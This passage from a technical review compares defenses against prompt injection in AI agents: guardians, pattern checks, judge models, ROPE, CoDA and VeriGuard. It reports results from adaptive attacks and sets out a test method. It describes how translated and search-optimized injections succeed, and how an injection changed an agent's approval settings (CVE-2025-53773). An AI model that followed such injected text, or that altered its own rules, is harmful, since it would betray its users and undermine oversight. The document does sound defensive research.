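| 48 general security rules in the agent's prompt | 26.6% | 81.0% |
| A warning that names the exact attack | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Guardian filters each file when the agent requests it | 12.9% | 82.8% |
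| Guardian rewrites all the files beforehand | 7.2% | 87.0% |

The guardian did better than a warning about the exact attack, which no real defender could write in advance. As with fresh-context review, the guardian was the same model as the agent, with a narrower task and less context. But it acted before the agent read anything, so the experiment can't separate the effect of different information from the effect of filtering first. With two other models, the guardian reduced attack success to 5% or less, but the agents' task completion fell by four to seven percentage points.

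The guardian still reads the attacker's text. The researchers reworded the injections by translating the files into Spanish and Japanese and by using an automated search. They then looked at 43 combinations that were especially vulnerable to the new wordings. Without a guardian, at least one version of the attack succeeded in 81.4% of them. This fell to 39.5% when the guardian rewrote the files beforehand and 18.6% when it filtered them on request. The search targeted an agent with no guardian, so an attacker who optimized against the guardian could probably do better.

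A check can avoid this exposure by using a record the attacker didn't write. In tests on payments, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that checks reading different records helped more than extra models reading the same record.

### What code adds to a judge

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on agent actions fail together. The test set contained 1,119 actions, 560 of which a good check should block. One check was ordinary code with 174 text patterns, and four others were judge models. Yang converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent checks that would produce it:

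n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the checks' individual miss rates. The table gives one example of each kind of pair.

| Pair | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed | Equivalent independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges, each missing 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Text patterns missing 13.4%, with a judge missing 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |

The patterns were less accurate than the second judge, but they caught more of what the first judge missed. A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. Adding patterns for cloud services cut the code's own miss rate by 20%, but the new patterns caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions, but it caught two or three that each panel missed when Yang counted requests for human review as misses.

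These figures probably overstate how well the patterns work, because their developers had tuned or patched them on two of the three collections. On the third, the patterns missed 52.9% of harmful actions. Nobody tried to evade the patterns in these tests, and an attacker who knows them can write an action that matches none. A policy that forbids everything it doesn't list, as Conseca's does, avoids that weakness, but its protection then depends on the model that writes the list.

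### ROPE: choosing from an audited table

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) gives the rule author less freedom than Conseca does. The model chooses among a few rules about where a value may come from, and doesn't write its own conditions.

1. Before deployment, a model lists every tool that can change something or send data out. It marks the sensitive details of each call, such as the payee, and gives each a default rule. People review this table.
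2. When a request arrives, a model called the *router* reads the request, the table and some facts about the user's account. It identifies the sources the user mentioned and can replace a default rule for this task. It never reads a tool result.
3. As the agent works, ordinary code labels what the agent reads by origin. It uses information from the platform, such as an email's verified sender, and ignores what the text claims about itself.
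4. Before a call that changes something, code checks its sensitive details.

The code allows a call to tool f at step t only if, for every sensitive detail p,

x_p ∈ Adm_t(π_r(f, p)),

where x_p is the proposed value, π_r(f, p) is the rule for that detail under request r, and Adm_t is the set of values that the rule accepts so far.

In one test task, Lily emails the user a link to a document, and the user asks the agent to summarize the document and send her the summary. Nobody gives the agent Lily's address, but it appears in her verified email, so ROPE accepts it. ROPE would reject an address that appeared only in the document, however persuasive the surrounding text. The rules stay fixed while the set of accepted values grows, so the agent can use facts it discovers during the task, which Conseca's policy author had to guess. This also means no model has to judge hostile text.

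The code also requires a value to appear in an accepted source by itself and not just as part of a longer string, so a source that mentions "notevil.com" doesn't permit "evil.com". This requirement avoids the kind of loose matching in Alice's email policy.

On AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against ROPE. The agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% without a defense, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. The router in this test was a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8.

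The researchers then tried three cheaper routers, including GPT-4o-mini itself, and the attack success rate rose to between 1.6% and 5.8%. When they made the default rules a minimum, so that the router could tighten a rule but never loosen it, the rate fell to zero with all three. Such a minimum limits the harm a bad rule author can do, whatever causes its mistakes.

This minimum doesn't limit over-refusal. In this test, the agent completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of its tasks with the minimum in place and the cheaper routers writing the rules. It completed 25.0% with the default rules and no router, also with no successful attacks.

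Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write never reaches a detail that requires a trusted origin. The proof assumes that the platform reports origins truthfully, the table includes every dangerous detail, and the user's records stay clean. It doesn't cover free text, such as the body of a message, or injections that steer the agent toward the wrong choice among accepted values.

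The 51 attacks that succeeded across the standard tests are consistent with those limits. In 23, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user. In 21, it sent harmful content to a permitted destination, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had relied entirely on text the attacker could write for a sensitive detail.

For the same reason, ROPE can also block the user's own requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill. ROPE blocks the payment because it cannot distinguish a real account number in the bill from a forged one. When there was no attack, ROPE blocked something in 96 of the tasks that failed, and 83 of those were of this kind.

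### Constrained diffusion agents

A check can also act while the model is still writing. Most language models write from left to right, but a *diffusion language model* starts with random or blank text and refines a whole passage over many steps. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDA, a system that uses this kind of model. At every refinement step, CoDA applies a policy written from the user's request before any injection arrives.

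At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible words at each position. Code finds the parts of the draft that the policy covers, such as a tool's name or a recipient, and replaces the model's prediction x̂ with the closest one the policy permits:

x̃ = arg min D_KL(y ‖ x̂), over all permitted y.

D_KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the policy allows only Alice as a recipient and the model is about to name Eve, the code suppresses Eve's name and the model continues from there. Because the code doesn't refuse the call, an injection that asks the agent to send something to Eve could, in principle, end with the agent sending it to Alice.

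The experiments tested two sets of policies with the same enforcement, so any difference in results came from the policies. For the first set, people checked and revised a model's drafts over several rounds. No attack succeeded on any of the four groups of AgentDojo tasks, even when the attacker could try 100 different injections in each scenario. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Opus 5 wrote each policy in the second set in one attempt, and attacks succeeded in around 10% of the banking scenarios and in none of the others. The revised policies give an upper limit on protection, because the researchers used test results to improve some of them.

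The instructions given to the policy-writing models suggest one possible cause. CoDA can take permitted payees from the user's request, but if the request names none, CoDA does not restrict payees. A user who asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file might therefore get no protection against a forged payee, whereas ROPE refuses to pay in the same situation.

### What a proof covers

In *VeriGuard*, the proof concerns the policy itself. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system in which a model turns a security request, such as "no emails to non-company addresses", into a Python function that allows or denies an action. A separate model call writes the conditions the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or chooses the likeliest reading if no user is available. It runs automatically generated tests on the function, then passes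 it to Nagini, a program that tries to prove

{C_pre} p {C_post}.

A successful proof means that if the inputs satisfy the conditions C_pre when the function p starts, the result will satisfy C_post when p ends. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

A test covers only the inputs someone tried, but a proof covers every input that meets the starting conditions. It could establish, for example, that the function never approves a recipient who isn't on a given list. But because a proof checks the code against a formal specification, not against the user's wishes, it can't establish that the list is right or that the user was worried about recipients at all.

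In VeriGuard, models write the function and the conditions it must meet from the same request, so one misunderstanding can end up in both. If both treat any address containing "@work.com" as a company address, Nagini can prove that they match. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the conditions by hand. The solver in Progent has the same kind of limit, since it compares one policy with another. *APEX* (2026) turns the request into a fixed "authorization contract" before the agent reads untrusted content, but its proof also assumes that the contract matches the user's task.

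VeriGuard's second gap appears at run time, when another model extracts the proven function's inputs, such as a list of recipients, from the agent's text. In an example from the paper's instructions, the text gives an email address for one recipient and only a name for the other, but the sample output contains addresses for both. An attacker who misled the extracting model could get the proven function to approve a false description of the action.

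The experiments provide little evidence of what the proof adds. On ASB, VeriGuard reduced attack success to zero with each of four models, but so did a simpler defense that asked a model whether each action complied with the policy. VeriGuard's advantage was that the agent completed more of its tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 63.3%, against 40.2% with the simpler defense. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the proof step. Blocking made a clearer difference, since 11.9% of attacks succeeded when the system only told the agent about a violation and asked for a new plan.

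### Asking a person

The user has the authority to say what the task was, which no proof can establish. But the reliability of the user's approval depends on the information on the screen and how carefully the user reads it.

Most experiments on these systems, including those on Progent and DRIFT, assume a reviewer instead of testing one. Yang shows that this assumption can affect results. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer, and its miss rate is 8.4 percentage points higher if the reviewer approves all of them than if the reviewer stops them all. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed when the scoring of these referrals changed, and Yang had no data on how real reviewers behave.

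Tsai and Bagdasarian's concern that frequent requests wear users down is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it. It is hard to measure from ordinary use because harmful requests may be rare. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful request about once every 20 days, and someone who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show that a user is careless. A proper test would plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and compare how often users approve the harmful ones at the start of a session and after hours of use.

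Attackers already target people as well as models. Christodorescu and colleagues list human weakness as a factor in two of eleven real attacks on agents, including one on ChatGPT Operator, which browses the web for its user.

A designer can at least avoid asking the user about things they can't judge, such as which of two similarly named tools is safe. A request would be more useful if it showed the exact payee and amount, and that the account number had appeared only in an email from a new sender. Code could produce that message from origin labels like ROPE's. A summary by the agent would be less reliable, because the agent has read the email and could have been steered by it.

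### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor applies to its rules as well. If an agent can edit its own policy file, permission to write files lets it give itself any other permission. In 2025, a flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) let a prompt injection change the settings that control when the agent needs approval. Christodorescu and colleagues also classify an attack on Amp, another coding agent, as a failure of tamper resistance.

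The rules should therefore belong to a different account or machine from the agent's. The agent may propose a change, but a separate program or person should apply it. The same protection has to cover the enforcement code, any setting that can switch it off, and the record of past approvals.

File permissions don't prevent indirect changes. Suppose a policy lets the agent pay anyone on the user's list of saved payees. If the agent saves an account number from a hostile email to that list, it can later pay that account and pass the check. ROPE deals with this by checking what the agent writes to trusted records. Each value must satisfy a rule at least as strict as any rule that will later rely on that record. The paper proves, one action at a time, that records that start clean stay clean if every write meets this condition.

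A defense that learns from experience, such as SED, can't completely isolate its rules from the agent, because the agent's behavior determines which rules the defense writes. An operator can still hold new rules for review and keep a record linking each rule to the episode it came from. If an episode turns out to be an attack, the operator can find and remove every rule that depends on it.

### Attacks that adapt to the defense

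Narisetty and colleagues describe adaptive attacks on twelve defenses, which come from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Each attack is a loop in which the attacker proposes some inputs, tries them on the defended system and uses the most successful to write better ones. The researchers ran versions of this loop using gradients, reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model rewrites the inputs. They also held a competition with more than 500 people.

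The adaptive search raised attack success rates sharply against some defenses. Spotlighting marks trusted text so that the model can recognize it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. Standard AgentDojo attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defenses, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with standard attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

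Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defense worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear again. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know this design and 95% of the time when the attacker did. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

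The researchers matched the attack to each defense, so the figures can't be used to rank the defenses. None of the twelve defenses restricted an agent to a list of permitted actions checked by code, and the same attacks may not work as well against a defense that does. Later tests support this distinction. On AgentDyn, with Qwen3-235B as the agent, the AutoDojo search raised attack success against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%, while Ma, Xiao and colleagues report a negligible effect on ROPE. ROPE and AutoDojo have the same lead author, so an attack on ROPE by another team would be useful.

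These searches optimize text for the agent to read. If the rule author never sees that text, the search can't influence the rules, and a low success rate doesn't show how the rule author would respond to an attack aimed at it.

### A test aimed at the rule author

A test of the rule author needs to examine the rules as well as the agent's behavior, because a cautious agent can behave safely even when a rule is bad.

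1. Score the rules before running the agent. For each test request, people list the actions the task needs and the actions the rule must not allow, then compare the model's rule with both lists. The requests should include legitimate ones that resemble attacks, such as adding a colleague to a private channel, and some that depend on data the author can't read.
2. Attack every input the author receives. Depending on the system, this could mean text pasted into the request, file names, subject lines, tool results, the agent's stated reasons or records of past tasks. The attacker should see the resulting rule and revise the text. One search should reward rules that permit a chosen harmful action, and another should reward rules that block the user's own task.
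3. Replace the agent with a program that simply proposes the harmful action. This reveals what the rule would let through if the agent failed. To estimate the second factor in the joint-failure formula, count only the attacks that also fooled the real agent.
4. Run the complete system, with and without attacks. If rules persist, continue with harmless tasks afterward and count wrongful refusals there as well, since a test of the rule alone can miss an agent that applies it too broadly.
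5. Run the same tasks with a fixed set of default rules and no rule author. ROPE's cheaper routers would have looked acceptable on attack success alone, but this comparison shows that they made the agent less useful.

Testing each part separately doesn't replace the fourth step. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the combined system was estimated from its individual safeguards to wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it actually refused 83%. Wherever the data were good enough to compare, the estimate also understated how many attacks would get through.

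The results should include the number of attempts. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 60 failed attempts, the rate could still be 5%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 attempts with no successes. These limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested, so the attacker has to keep revising the attacks.

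The rule author can also change without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge and received Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call. A developer should record the rule author's model name too, and repeat the test when it changes.
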